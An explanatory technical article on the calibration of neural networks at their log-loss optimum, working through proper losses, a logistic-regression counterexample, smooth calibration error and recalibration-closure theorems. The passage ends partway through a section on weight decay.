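# Why small or capacity-limited neural networks can be miscalibrated at their log-loss optimum

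## Log loss, calibration and limited model families

Many neural networks output probabilities. An image classifier assigns one to each possible label, and a language model assigns one to every possible next piece of text. Such probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other figure the forecaster gives. Engineers usually train these networks by minimizing log loss, a measure of error that is lowest, over all conceivable predictors, at the true probabilities, which are calibrated. But a network too small or too simple to compute the true probabilities can be miscalibrated even at the lowest log loss it can reach. It may be overconfident (probabilities too close to 0 and 1) or underconfident (probabilities too close to the middle),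 and more data of the same kind will not change that.

### Calibration and proper losses

For each input x, a predictor gives a probability f(x) that a yes-or-no event happens. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor is calibrated when, for every value v that it outputs, the average of y over all inputs with f(x) = v is v.

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate the practical value of calibration with the decision to carry an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry an umbrella whenever it was at least 0.1. If a forecast is calibrated, even if it is crude, applying the same rule to it is still the best strategy based on the forecast alone. If it is miscalibrated, the user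 must first work out how far to trust it.

Calibration is also a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give a 60% and a 30% chance of rain for the same day without contradiction, because each figure is an average over a different set of days.

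Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. For an event with true probability p, a forecast of q has this expected loss, with this slope:

L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

L′(q) = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

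The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest at q = p. A loss with this property is called proper. The Brier score, (q − y)², is also proper, but the absolute difference, |q − y|, is not. Its expected value, p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, is linear in q, so minimizing it for an event with probability 0.6 gives a prediction of q = 1.

### Splitting the loss

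The algebra above treats one event with one probability. A predictor that must cover many kinds of input with limited means faces a harder problem, and statisticians analyse it by splitting the expected loss in two. For each output v, let c(v) be the frequency with which the event happens among the inputs that receive v. Then

expected log loss = average of KL(c(v) ‖ v) + average of H(c(v)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the extra log loss from forecasting v when the frequency is c(v). It is zero only when v = c(v). H is the entropy, −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c), which is the loss that remains when the forecast is c. The first average is the calibration error, in units of log loss, and the second is the loss left after perfect recalibration. They are also commonly called reliability and refinement loss, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), which credits DeGroot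 and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that proper losses in general split this way. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) restated the split in a more usable form in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. The second term is the lowest loss achievable by applying a function to the predictor's output, and the calibration error is the most loss that such a function could remove.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of input, say cloudy and clear mornings. The chance of rain is 0.9 on cloudy mornings and 0.1 on clear ones. The paper's predictor always gives 0.5. The table adds three more predictors for comparison.

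| Forecast on cloudy / clear mornings | Expected log loss | Calibration error | Loss left after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.441 | 0.116 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.409 | 0.084 | 0.325 |

Suppose that only the predictors in the first and last rows are available. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated and the other is overconfident, but the overconfident one has a much lower loss. Its calibration error adds 0.084 to the loss, while distinguishing the two kinds of morning reduces the loss by 0.368. Minimizing log loss over these two predictors therefore selects the miscalibrated one.

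Charpentier and Fernandes Machado further divide the remainder into two parts. Of the 0.693 in the first row, 0.325 is randomness that no predictor could remove by knowing the morning sky, and 0.368 is information lost by giving both kinds of morning the same probability. Recalibration cannot recover that information because its only input is the probability 0.5.

Berta and colleagues also found that the two terms reached their minima at different times during the training of an 18-layer image classifier, and that neither was at its minimum when loss on held-out data was lowest. This alone does not show that limited capacity was the cause. The typical case they describe is a network that separates its training examples very well and becomes too confident on new ones.

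### Model families and recalibration maps

A model family is the set of all predictors that one architecture of a given size can compute by some setting of its weights. Its population optimum is the member with the lowest expected loss on the true data distribution, which training would find with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Gopalan and Hu note that, for a proper loss, this member is the family's closest approximation to the true probabilities, by a measure that depends on the loss. It can still be miscalibrated, as the choice between two rows of the table showed.

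Most networks compute an unbounded number, the logit, which a fixed function then turns into a probability. For a yes-or-no event with predicted probability q, the logit is t = ln(q/(1 − q)), and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts it back to q. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, 2.20 to 0.9 and 3.89 to 0.98. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials.

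A recalibration map is a function that corrects a model's output probability or logit without using the input again. The simplest in common use is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, the temperature. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced it as a calibration method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and chose the temperature that gave the lowest log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes a model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. In the table, a temperature of about 1.77 turns 0.98 / 0.02 into 0.9 / 0.1, and a temperature of about 0.39 turns 0.7 / 0.3 into the same probabilities. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

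A single scaling factor is often enough in theory too. Berta and colleagues studied a linear classifier on two equally common classes whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance and opposite means. They proved that if the weights point roughly in the right direction, rescaling them by some factor brings the calibration error to zero and leaves the refinement error unchanged.

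### Two measures of calibration error

Most experiments report the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between predicted probability and observed frequency. It is 0.08 for the forecasts 0.98 / 0.02 and 0.2 for 0.7 / 0.3. Those two predictors are much closer on the log-loss measure, at 0.084 and 0.116, because log loss weighs a given discrepancy more heavily near 0 and 1. Real models seldom output the same number twice, so researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction with the observed frequency in each bin. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier before temperature scaling and 1.3% after.

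A small change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in ECE. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common inputs. The event always happens for the first and never for the second. A predictor that gives 0.5 to both has an ECE of 0. If it instead gives 0.51 to the first and 0.49 to the second, its ECE rises to 0.49. Binning does not fix this, because the binned ECE is either 0 or about one half depending on whether the number of equal bins is odd or even.

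The smooth calibration error is the largest average of (y − f(x)) · η(f(x)) over all functions η that take values between −1 and 1 and change no faster than the prediction. It is about 0.005 for the outputs 0.51 and 0.49. Proofs use it instead of ECE because ECE can jump when predictions move slightly, whereas moving the predictions by an average of d changes the smooth calibration error by at most 2d.

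The calibration error in the log-loss split jumps in the same way. For the outputs 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.67, because an unrestricted recalibration map may send 0.51 to 1 and 0.49 to 0. It would be unreasonable to expect a network to include such an abrupt jump. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a post-processing gap, which is the most that any recalibration map from an allowed set could reduce the expected loss. For log loss, the allowed maps add a correction to the logit that is at most 4 in size and changes no faster than the logit itself.

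Experimenters can estimate this kind of gap directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes tests that hold a language model fixed, fit corrections that receive only its predictions, and measure how far the log loss falls on held-out text. Any fall is a lower bound on the calibration error. A small fall does not prove that the error is small, since a more flexible correction might reduce the loss further.

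### Three causes of miscalibration

Measured miscalibration can come from finite training data, an objective other than log loss, or a limit of the model family. Discussions of neural networks often fail to distinguish these causes, though their remedies differ.

With finite data, the weights that minimize training loss may differ from those that minimize expected loss over the population. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) separate this effect by noting that the expected calibration error (ECE) on new data is at most the ECE on the training data plus the difference between the two. In their experiments on small images, networks of many designs were close to calibrated on their training sets, so almost all of their calibration error on new images came from this difference, which shrinks with more data. A language model trained in one pass over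 an enormous body of text has little of this problem, and Błasiok and colleagues treat its training loss as practically the same as its expected loss.

The objective matters because developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a wrong guess earns the same reward as no answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and prompted it to state its confidence as a number. The ECE was 0.37, compared with 0.03 when they subtracted a Brier score from the reward. Accuracy was almost unchanged (62.1% with the Brier score, 63.0% without).

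On HotpotQA, the original model's stated confidences were even worse calibrated than those of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward, with an ECE of 0.53. The harm from that reward is clearer on six other datasets, where the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. A confidence that a model writes out as text also differs from the probabilities that log loss trains. Still, the choice of reward can push the error either way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests a range of reward schemes, and those near one end of the range produced relatively overconfident models, while those near the other end produced relatively underconfident ones.

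A limited model family can cause miscalibration even with unlimited data, log loss as the objective and a perfect optimizer. Błasiok and colleagues point out that logistic regression is not always well calibrated, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, described it as well calibrated by default because it optimizes log loss directly. They also point out that the minimizer of a proper loss can be far from calibrated even when the family contains perfectly calibrated members. Their counterexample is a logistic regression with a single input.

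A model at the population optimum of log loss within its family can be miscalibrated only if every recalibration map that would lower its expected loss produces a model outside the family. Suppose that dividing a network's logits by 1.77 would lower its expected loss. If another setting of the same network's weights computes the divided logits, then the original setting was not the population optimum. In the choice between 0.5 / 0.5 and 0.98 / 0.02, the family did not contain the corrected predictor, 0.9 / 0.1.

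Whether a small network is miscalibrated at its log-loss optimum depends on which functions its model family can represent, not on the training sample. Measurements on trained networks seldom isolate this effect, because network size also affects the error from finite data. Adding units may let the network represent a correction that the smaller network could not, but it also makes overfitting a limited training sample easier.

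## Why the best model in a family can be miscalibrated

The counterexample that Błasiok and colleagues give, a logistic regression with one input, is simple enough to solve completely.

### Two overlapping classes

Classes 0 and 1 are equally likely. The input x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 in class 0, and between −1 and 3 in class 1. The ranges overlap between −1 and 1, where half of all inputs fall. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0 for x below −1, 1/2 in the overlap and 1 for x above 1. A predictor that outputs these probabilities has an expected log loss of half of ln 2, or about 0.347, because the class is uncertain only in the overlap.

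Logistic regression computes the logit ax + b and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function. In effect it is a neural network with no hidden units. The two classes are mirror images of each other, so the best b is 0 and the expected loss depends only on the slope a:

L(a) = ¼ ∫ ln(1 + e^(−ax)) dx, with x running from −1 to 3

The loss is lowest at a slope of about 1.447, where it is 0.424. It is 0.439 at a slope of 1 and 0.508 at a slope of 3. A steeper curve lowers the loss outside the overlap, where the class is certain, but raises it inside, where the best prediction is 1/2. At the best slope these two effects balance, so the errors y − f(x), weighted by x, average to zero.

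The model is still miscalibrated despite that balance. Its predictions run from 0.013 to 0.987, and every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 comes from the overlap. Class 1 occurs half the time there, whether the model gives it 0.3 or 0.75, so a prediction of 0.75 is overconfident. Every prediction above 0.81 comes from beyond the overlap, where class 1 always occurs, so a prediction of 0.9 is underconfident. The ECE is 0.118. On average the model is overconfident, because it gives its predicted class a mean probability of 0.80 and that class is correct 75% of the time.

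The only perfectly calibrated member of the family is the constant 1/2, which has a slope of 0. With any other slope, each input receives its own prediction, so calibration would require every prediction to equal the true probability for its input, and no sigmoid curve can match those probabilities. The constant has a log loss of 0.693, far above the best model's 0.424, so minimizing log loss does not select it.

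Temperature scaling cannot fix the model either. Dividing the logit by a constant gives another logistic regression with a different slope, and 1.447 is already the best slope. A helpful correction would have to flatten the curve in the middle and steepen it at both ends.

Two hidden units are enough for that. A ReLU, the most common kind of hidden unit, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with this logit:

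t(x) = c · [ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)]

In the overlap both units output 0, so the logit is 0 and the probability is exactly 1/2. The logit has slope c both above 1 and below −1, so as c grows the probabilities approach 1 above the overlap and 0 below it. For large c the loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by about 0.206/c, and the ECE is about 0.173/c.

| Predictor | Expected log loss | ECE |
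|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Best logistic regression | 0.424 | 0.118 |
| Two hidden units, c = 3 | 0.415 | 0.058 |
| Two hidden units, c = 10 | 0.367 | 0.017 |
| Two hidden units, c = 100 | 0.349 | 0.002 |
| True probabilities | 0.347 | 0 |

The two units could take the logit of the fitted logistic regression as their input instead of x, with the thresholds moved from ±1 to ±1.447. They would then form a recalibration map, and the logistic family is miscalibrated at its optimum because it cannot represent this map.

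### Calibration as the absence of a useful correction

A loss is strictly proper if the true probability is the only prediction that minimizes its expected value, as is the case for log loss and the Brier score. Błasiok and colleagues show that, under any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no recalibration map, however irregular, lowers its expected loss.

This follows from the split of the loss described earlier. Remapping the model's outputs can lower the loss by at most the calibration error, and replacing each output v with the observed frequency c(v) achieves this full reduction. With a strictly proper loss, the calibration error is zero only if v and c(v) already agree.

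In the example, this map sends every prediction between 0.19 and 0.81 to 1/2, every prediction above 0.81 to 1, and every prediction below 0.19 to 0. It lowers the log loss from 0.424 to 0.347, so calibration error accounts for 0.078 of the logistic model's loss.

Foster and Vohra proved a closely related result for the squared loss in 1998. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that it extends to all proper losses. If a model is perfectly calibrated, recalibrating it cannot reduce any proper loss, even one it wasn't trained on.

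Suppose a family is closed under recalibration, meaning that it contains every recalibrated version of each of its predictors. No member has a lower loss than the population optimum, so recalibrating the optimum cannot lower its loss, and the optimum must therefore be calibrated. This holds even if the family is far too crude to approximate the true probabilities.

Decision trees are the standard example. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, and outputs the number stored there. Recalibrating a tree changes only the numbers in its leaves, so the result is another tree of the same size. The best tree of any fixed size is therefore calibrated. On the overlapping classes, the best tree with a single question tests whether x is above 1 and outputs 1 if so and 1/3 if not. Both numbers match the observed frequencies, so its calibration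 error is zero, although its log loss of 0.477 is worse than the logistic regression's 0.424.

A tree is calibrated whichever splits it uses, as long as its leaf values are optimal for those splits. For example, a tree that splits on whether x is above 0 and outputs 3/4 or 1/4 has a loss of 0.562 and is also perfectly calibrated.

Closure is sufficient for calibration but not necessary. A family containing only the constant 1/2 is not closed, yet it is calibrated at its optimum on the overlapping classes. Calibration also depends on the data. If the inputs in the two classes instead followed normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, the true logit would be 2x. Logistic regression would then match the true probabilities and be perfectly calibrated, even though it would still not be closed.

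### How much a gentle correction can gain

A family of neural networks of fixed size cannot be closed under every map, however irregular. If we consider only gentle corrections, the result needs a quantitative form, which Błasiok and colleagues prove for the squared loss, or Brier score.

The allowed maps change a prediction f to f + η(f), where the correction η changes no faster than the prediction and the result stays between 0 and 1. Writing smCE for the smooth calibration error, the theorem states that for every predictor and every distribution of data,

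smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · smCE.

The proof starts by expanding the loss of the corrected predictor:

E[(y − f − η)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²]

The correction therefore lowers the loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. By the definition of the smooth calibration error, E[(y − f)η] is at most smCE, and E[η²] is never negative, so no allowed correction can lower the loss by more than 2 · smCE. This proves the upper bound.

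For the lower bound, let η be the function that attains the smooth calibration error, and let β = E[(y − f)η] = smCE. Adding βη to f is a gentler correction than adding η, because β is at most 1. It lowers the loss by 2β² − β²E[η²], which is at least β² because η lies between −1 and 1. If the corrected prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest endpoint brings it closer to both possible outcomes and lowers the loss further. The correction is still gentle enough after this adjustment, so the gap is at least smCE².

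Neither constant in these bounds can be improved. The lower bound is exact for a fair coin and a constant prediction of 1/2 + ε, where the smooth calibration error is ε and the gap is ε². The upper bound is nearly exact for the earlier predictor with outputs of 0.51 and 0.49, which has a smooth calibration error of 0.0049 and a gap of 0.0097.

A predictor with a small smooth calibration error can still gain a lot from an abrupt recalibration map. Gopalan and colleagues show that, for some proper losses, such a map can reduce the expected loss from 1 to 0 even when the smooth calibration error is arbitrarily small. A small smooth error does guarantee that the predictions are close to calibrated, because it is always within a factor of two of the lower distance to calibration, which is roughly the smallest average change to the predictions that could make them calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues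 also prove that adding a little random noise to the predictions limits the gains from abrupt maps, because the noise blurs the maps' jumps.

### Why log loss needs logits

The same theorem fails for log loss if the corrections act on probabilities. Suppose that two inputs are equally common, with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and that a predictor gives them probabilities of 0.000001 and 0.999999. The smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but the expected log loss is 1.38 because one case in ten has a loss of nearly 14. A gentle correction that moves the predictions to 0.1 and 0.9 reduces the expected loss to 0.325. This reduction of 1.06 is more than twenty times the smooth calibration error, and it grows without limit as the original predictions approach 0 and 1.

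Błasiok and colleagues solve this by letting the correction act on the logit. Their choice also suits neural networks, since any extra layers normally go before the final sigmoid and so operate on logits. As a function of the logit t, log loss is

ln(1 + e^t) − yt.

Its slope is the predicted probability minus y, and its curvature is f(1 − f), which never exceeds 1/4. For the logit corrections of at most 4 introduced earlier, the matching version of the smooth calibration error uses test functions η that lie between −1 and 1 and change at most a quarter as fast as the logit. With smCE now measured in this way,

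2 · smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4 · smCE.

The curvature limit gives a short proof. Log loss is convex in the logit, so it lies above its tangents, and adding a correction δ to the logit can lower the expected loss by at most E[(y − f)δ]. Every allowed δ is 4 times an allowed test function, so the gain is at most 4 · smCE. For the lower bound, let η be the test function that attains smCE. Adding βη to the logit lowers the expected loss by at least β · smCE − β²/8, because the curvature is at most 1/4. With β = 4 · smCE, this is 2 · smCE². These constants are the best possible.

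For the two extreme predictions above, the smooth calibration error on logits is 0.1, so the upper bound is 0.4. The largest allowed correction moves each logit by 4 towards zero and lowers the loss by just under 0.4. The gain is no longer unbounded because a correction of at most 4 cannot undo a logit of 13.8 in one step.

On the overlapping classes, the logistic regression has a smooth calibration error on logits of about 0.018, much smaller than its ECE of 0.118. Its overconfident predictions lie next to its underconfident ones, and a slowly changing test function cannot switch sign quickly enough to give both errors full weight. The theorem therefore gives a wide range for the post-processing gap, from 0.0006 to 0.071. Solving directly for the best allowed correction shows that the gap is 0.042. That correction sets the logit to 0 for x between about −0.62 and 0.62 and doubles its slope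 outside this range, which lowers the loss from 0.424 to 0.382.

One gentle correction thus captures a little over half of the available 0.078. A family closed under gentle corrections would also contain the result of correcting the model a second time, whose curve could be twice as steep again, and the results of any further corrections. No gentle correction can therefore improve the family's optimum. The post-processing gap there is zero, so the smooth calibration error is also zero, which happens only if the model is perfectly calibrated. The closure argument needs only gentle corrections, not the abrupt relabelling that decision trees allow.

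The theorem also covers families that are nearly closed. Suppose that for every gentle correction of its optimum, a family contains a model whose loss is at most 0.0002 higher than that of the corrected model. Since no model in the family has a lower loss than the optimum, the post-processing gap is at most 0.0002, and the smooth calibration error is at most √(0.0002/2) = 0.01. By the same bound, a smooth calibration error of 0.05 means that some gentle correction would reduce log loss by at least 0.005. Both results also hold for the smooth calibration error on probabilities, which is never larger than the one on logits.

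### A price on complexity instead of a limit

A fixed size limit creates a problem for the closure argument. A network can usually apply a recalibration map to its own output if it has extra units or layers to spare, but the best network of a given size may already use everything it has. Błasiok and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the limit with a price. Let μ(f) measure the complexity of a model, for example its number of layers, and choose the model that minimizes

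E[(y − f)²] + λ · μ(f),

where λ is the price of one unit of complexity. Suppose that the family, now without a size limit, is closed under gentle recalibration, and that recalibrating a model adds at most 1 to its complexity. Then the chosen model has a post-processing gap of at most λ and a smooth calibration error of at most √λ.

A recalibrated version of the chosen model has a complexity penalty at most λ higher. If it lowered the expected loss by more than λ, its total of loss and penalty would be lower, and it would have been the minimizer instead. With log loss and corrections to the logit, the same reasoning bounds the smooth calibration error by √(λ/2). For the overlapping classes, the full correction lowers log loss by 0.078, so plain logistic regression could not be the minimizer if the two hidden units together added less than that to the penalty.

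Błasiok and colleagues also describe a search that works without a complexity penalty. It finds the best model of some size, then the best model with enough extra capacity for one recalibration map, and repeats until an enlargement lowers the expected squared loss by no more than a chosen amount α. The loss starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so the search stops after at most 1/α enlargements. The model before the last enlargement has a smooth calibration error of at most √α. Both procedures assume that training finds the best model at each size. Błasiok and colleagues link them to practice by conjecturing that ordinary training of neural networks behaves as if it penalized complexity, and they describe that link as heuristic.

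Training on a finite sample with a penalty on the squared size of the function, known as L₂ regularization, is closer to common practice. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) proves a bound for this case. If the family is closed under gentle recalibration and its members have a size of at most 1, the smooth calibration error on the training sample is at most √(λ + e), where λ is the weight of the penalty and e is the amount by which training missed the minimum. On new data, the bound has two more terms, one that grows with the flexibility of the family and one that shrinks as the sample grows.

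The closure assumption rarely holds for kernel methods, which predict with a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and the training inputs. With the Laplace kernel, where similarity falls off as e^(−|x − x′|), the family is closed when the input is a single number but not when it has several dimensions. With the Gaussian kernel, which squares the distance in the exponent, the family is not closed even when the input is a single number.

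Fujisawa and Futami still proved a calibration bound without closure, though a weaker one. They could do so because both kernels are universal, meaning that their weighted sums can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function. At a fixed penalty weight, the part of the bound that depends on the sample size n shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four times. A family can therefore be well calibrated if it approximates the corrections, even if it doesn't contain them.

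In their experiments on synthetic data with one input, the smooth calibration error first fell as the penalty's weight increased, because the model overfitted less, and then rose, because the model became too inflexible to fit the data. For kernel logistic regression, it fell again at extreme weights, because the model had collapsed to a constant equal to the overall frequency of the event. That constant is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell cases apart. Calibration error therefore need not decrease steadily as a family becomes more flexible. The same pattern appears with the overlapping classes, where the constant is calibrated, the logistic regression is not, and the network with two hidden units is.

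### More than two classes

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that choose among many classes, such as image classifiers and language models. With k classes, the model outputs a list p of k probabilities, and the outcome y is a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and 0 elsewhere. A correction adds a list of k numbers w, which may depend on p, to the logits. A model is calibrated with respect to a set of corrections if, for every w in the set, the product of w and the error y − p, summed over the classes, averages to zero.

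As before, a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no correction in the set lowers its expected log loss, provided that the set also contains the reverse and smaller versions of each correction. The slope of log loss with respect to the logits is p − y. If a small step in either direction along w doesn't help, the average slope along w must be zero, which is the calibration condition. Conversely, if the average slope is zero, convexity ensures that no step along w lowers expected log loss. When w may also depend on the input, the same theorem covers multicalibration, calibration within every group of inputs that a given class of functions can pick out.

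The quantitative version is

½ · CE² ≤ λ · gap ≤ CE,

where CE is the largest violation of the calibration condition, for corrections w of length at most 1. In this formula λ is no longer a penalty weight but a limit on how fast the predicted probabilities can change with the logits. Nakkiran and colleagues set it to 1/4, as for two classes with a single logit. That is too small in general. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the correct limit for the softmax function is 1/2 and that no smaller number will do. The bounds for log loss then become CE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · CE.

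The example of a fair coin shows that a limit of 1/4 is too small in general. Suppose a model with one logit per side gives the two sides probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. For the correction that raises one logit and lowers the other equally, CE is 0.071 and CE² is 0.005. The gap is also 0.005, but a limit of 1/4 would require at least 0.01. The limit of 1/4 is still valid for corrections that move only one class's logit, because that class's probability p then changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

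Confidence calibration uses corrections of this kind. It requires only that when the model gives its top class a probability of p, that class is right a fraction p of the time, so the corrections raise or lower the top class's logit by an amount that depends on its probability. Full calibration requires the class frequencies to match the predictions among all cases that receive the same complete list of k probabilities, so its corrections may depend on the whole list in any way. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that the number of samples needed even to estimate the smooth calibration error for full lists grows exponentially with k. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this set of corrections too large for a network to learn from data, so they expect language models trained on log loss to be confidence-calibrated but not fully calibrated.

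## Which corrections a network can make to its own outputs

The best model in a family is calibrated if the family also contains every gentle recalibration of that model. A family of fixed-size networks rarely contains all of them, but almost any network can add a constant to its logit or multiply it by one. Other corrections require extra hidden units, an extra layer or a wider output layer.

### Shifting and scaling the logit

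Most networks end in a weighted sum. The earlier layers turn the input into D numbers h₁, …, h_D, called features, and the output layer combines them into the logit

t = w₁h₁ + … + w_D h_D + b.

In logistic regression the features are simply the inputs. Training can set the weights w and the bias b freely.

Raising b slightly raises every logit by the same amount. The slope of log loss with respect to the logit is f − y, so the expected loss changes at the rate E[f − y], which must be zero at the population optimum. The same reasoning applies to each weight, which gives

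E[y − f] = 0 and E[(y − f) · hⱼ] = 0 for every feature hⱼ.

Multiplying each feature's equation by that feature's weight, multiplying E[y − f] = 0 by b, and adding everything up gives

E[(y − f) · t] = 0.

Because E[y − f] = 0, the average prediction equals the overall frequency of the event. By the equation for t, the expected loss has zero slope at a scaling factor of 1. The loss is convex in that factor, so temperature scaling cannot reduce it. No combination of a shift and a rescaling reduces it either, so Platt scaling, which fits both, would leave the model unchanged. These results require only that the output layer be at its optimum, so they hold for a network of any size, even if its earlier layers are far from their best settings.

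The remaining error is in the shape of the calibration curve, the graph of observed frequency against prediction. If a model's probabilities were too low when its logit t was below some value t₀ and too high when t was above it, as happens with t₀ = 0 in a uniformly overconfident model, then (y − f)(t − t₀) would be negative on average. But that average equals E[(y − f)t] − t₀E[y − f], which is zero. A calibration curve that departs from the diagonal must therefore cross the diagonal at least twice. The curve for the logistic regression on two overlapping classes crosses it three times.

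A model can still be overconfident on average. For a yes-or-no event, the condition on t also makes the gap between accuracy and confidence average to zero when each case is weighted by the size of its logit. A little underconfidence at large logits can therefore offset a lot of overconfidence at small ones, which is how the same logistic regression can be overconfident on average even at its best slope.

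With many classes, each class v has its own logit z_v, and the scaling condition becomes

E[Σ (y_v − p_v) · z_v] = 0, with the sum running over the classes.

For a given input, ln p_v differs from z_v by the same amount for every class, so the equation also holds with ln p_v in place of z_v. It then becomes the condition that the average log loss equals the average entropy of the model's own predictions. If a trained model's average entropy is lower than its loss, a temperature above 1 would reduce the loss, and if it is higher, a temperature below 1 would.

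### The calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians check for the same two errors in models that estimate a patient's risk. They fit a second logistic regression whose only input is the model's logit. The fitted coefficient is the calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the estimated risks are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. The calibration intercept, which should be 0, shows whether the risks are too high or too low overall. At the population optimum, no shift or rescaling of the logit lowers the log loss, so the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

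Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) call this weak calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models*. It is the second of their four levels of calibration, and each level implies the ones before it.

| Level | Requirement | When the log-loss optimum meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average prediction equals the event rate | With a free output bias |
| Weak | The intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | With free output weights as well |
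| Moderate | Among cases given probability v, the event happens a fraction v of the time | If the family also contains the bent corrections it needs |
| Strong | The prediction is right for every combination of inputs | If the family contains the true probabilities |

Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense, and *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines calibration this way. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a calibration curve close to the diagonal. For example, the logistic regression on the overlapping classes has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1 but is still miscalibrated.

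The guarantee covers only the population on which the loss is minimized. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its calibration intercept was −1.04 and its calibration slope 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme. Re-estimating its coefficients on the Innsbruck patients improved its calibration.

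### Errors that the features cannot predict

The equations for the individual features guarantee more than the intercept and slope. If a feature hⱼ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, then E[(y − f) · hⱼ] = 0 makes the average prediction within the group equal to the group's event rate.

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) call a predictor multiaccurate if its errors have almost no correlation with any function in a chosen class of functions of the input. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) contains the general result that fitting an output layer by minimizing the loss makes the predictor multiaccurate for the layer's features. This is because the slope of the loss with respect to a weight is the correlation between the errors and that weight's feature, and the slope is zero at the minimum. For squared loss, *Networked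 Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) gives a short proof that the errors of a linear regression are also uncorrelated with its output.

Multiaccuracy does not imply calibration. If an event happens half the time throughout a group, a model that predicts 0.2 for half the members and 0.8 for the rest has the correct average prediction, but both predictions are wrong. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration and has much weaker consequences. Calibration requires the errors to be uncorrelated with every function of the prediction, not only with the features. An output layer achieves this if weighted sums of its features can reproduce those functions.

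Errors can also reappear on other data. Kim and colleagues trained an image network on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs to classify gender, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on similar photographs. On a second collection of faces, it was wrong for 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. They then used features from the network's last layer to search for predictable errors. Correcting those errors lowered the error rate to 13.6% for women but raised it to 2.6% for men.

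These results do not contradict the theorem, because the new photographs came from a different population and the search was also run separately on the images classified as male and as female. A feature that counts only when the prediction is above 1/2 is not a weighted sum of the original features, so fitting the output layer does not remove errors that correlate with it.

### Weight decay, missing biases and tied embeddings

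Developers often add weight decay to the loss, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖². If it applies to the output weights but not to the bias, the conditions at the optimum become

E[(y − f) · hⱼ] = λwⱼ and E[(y − f) · t] = λ‖w‖².

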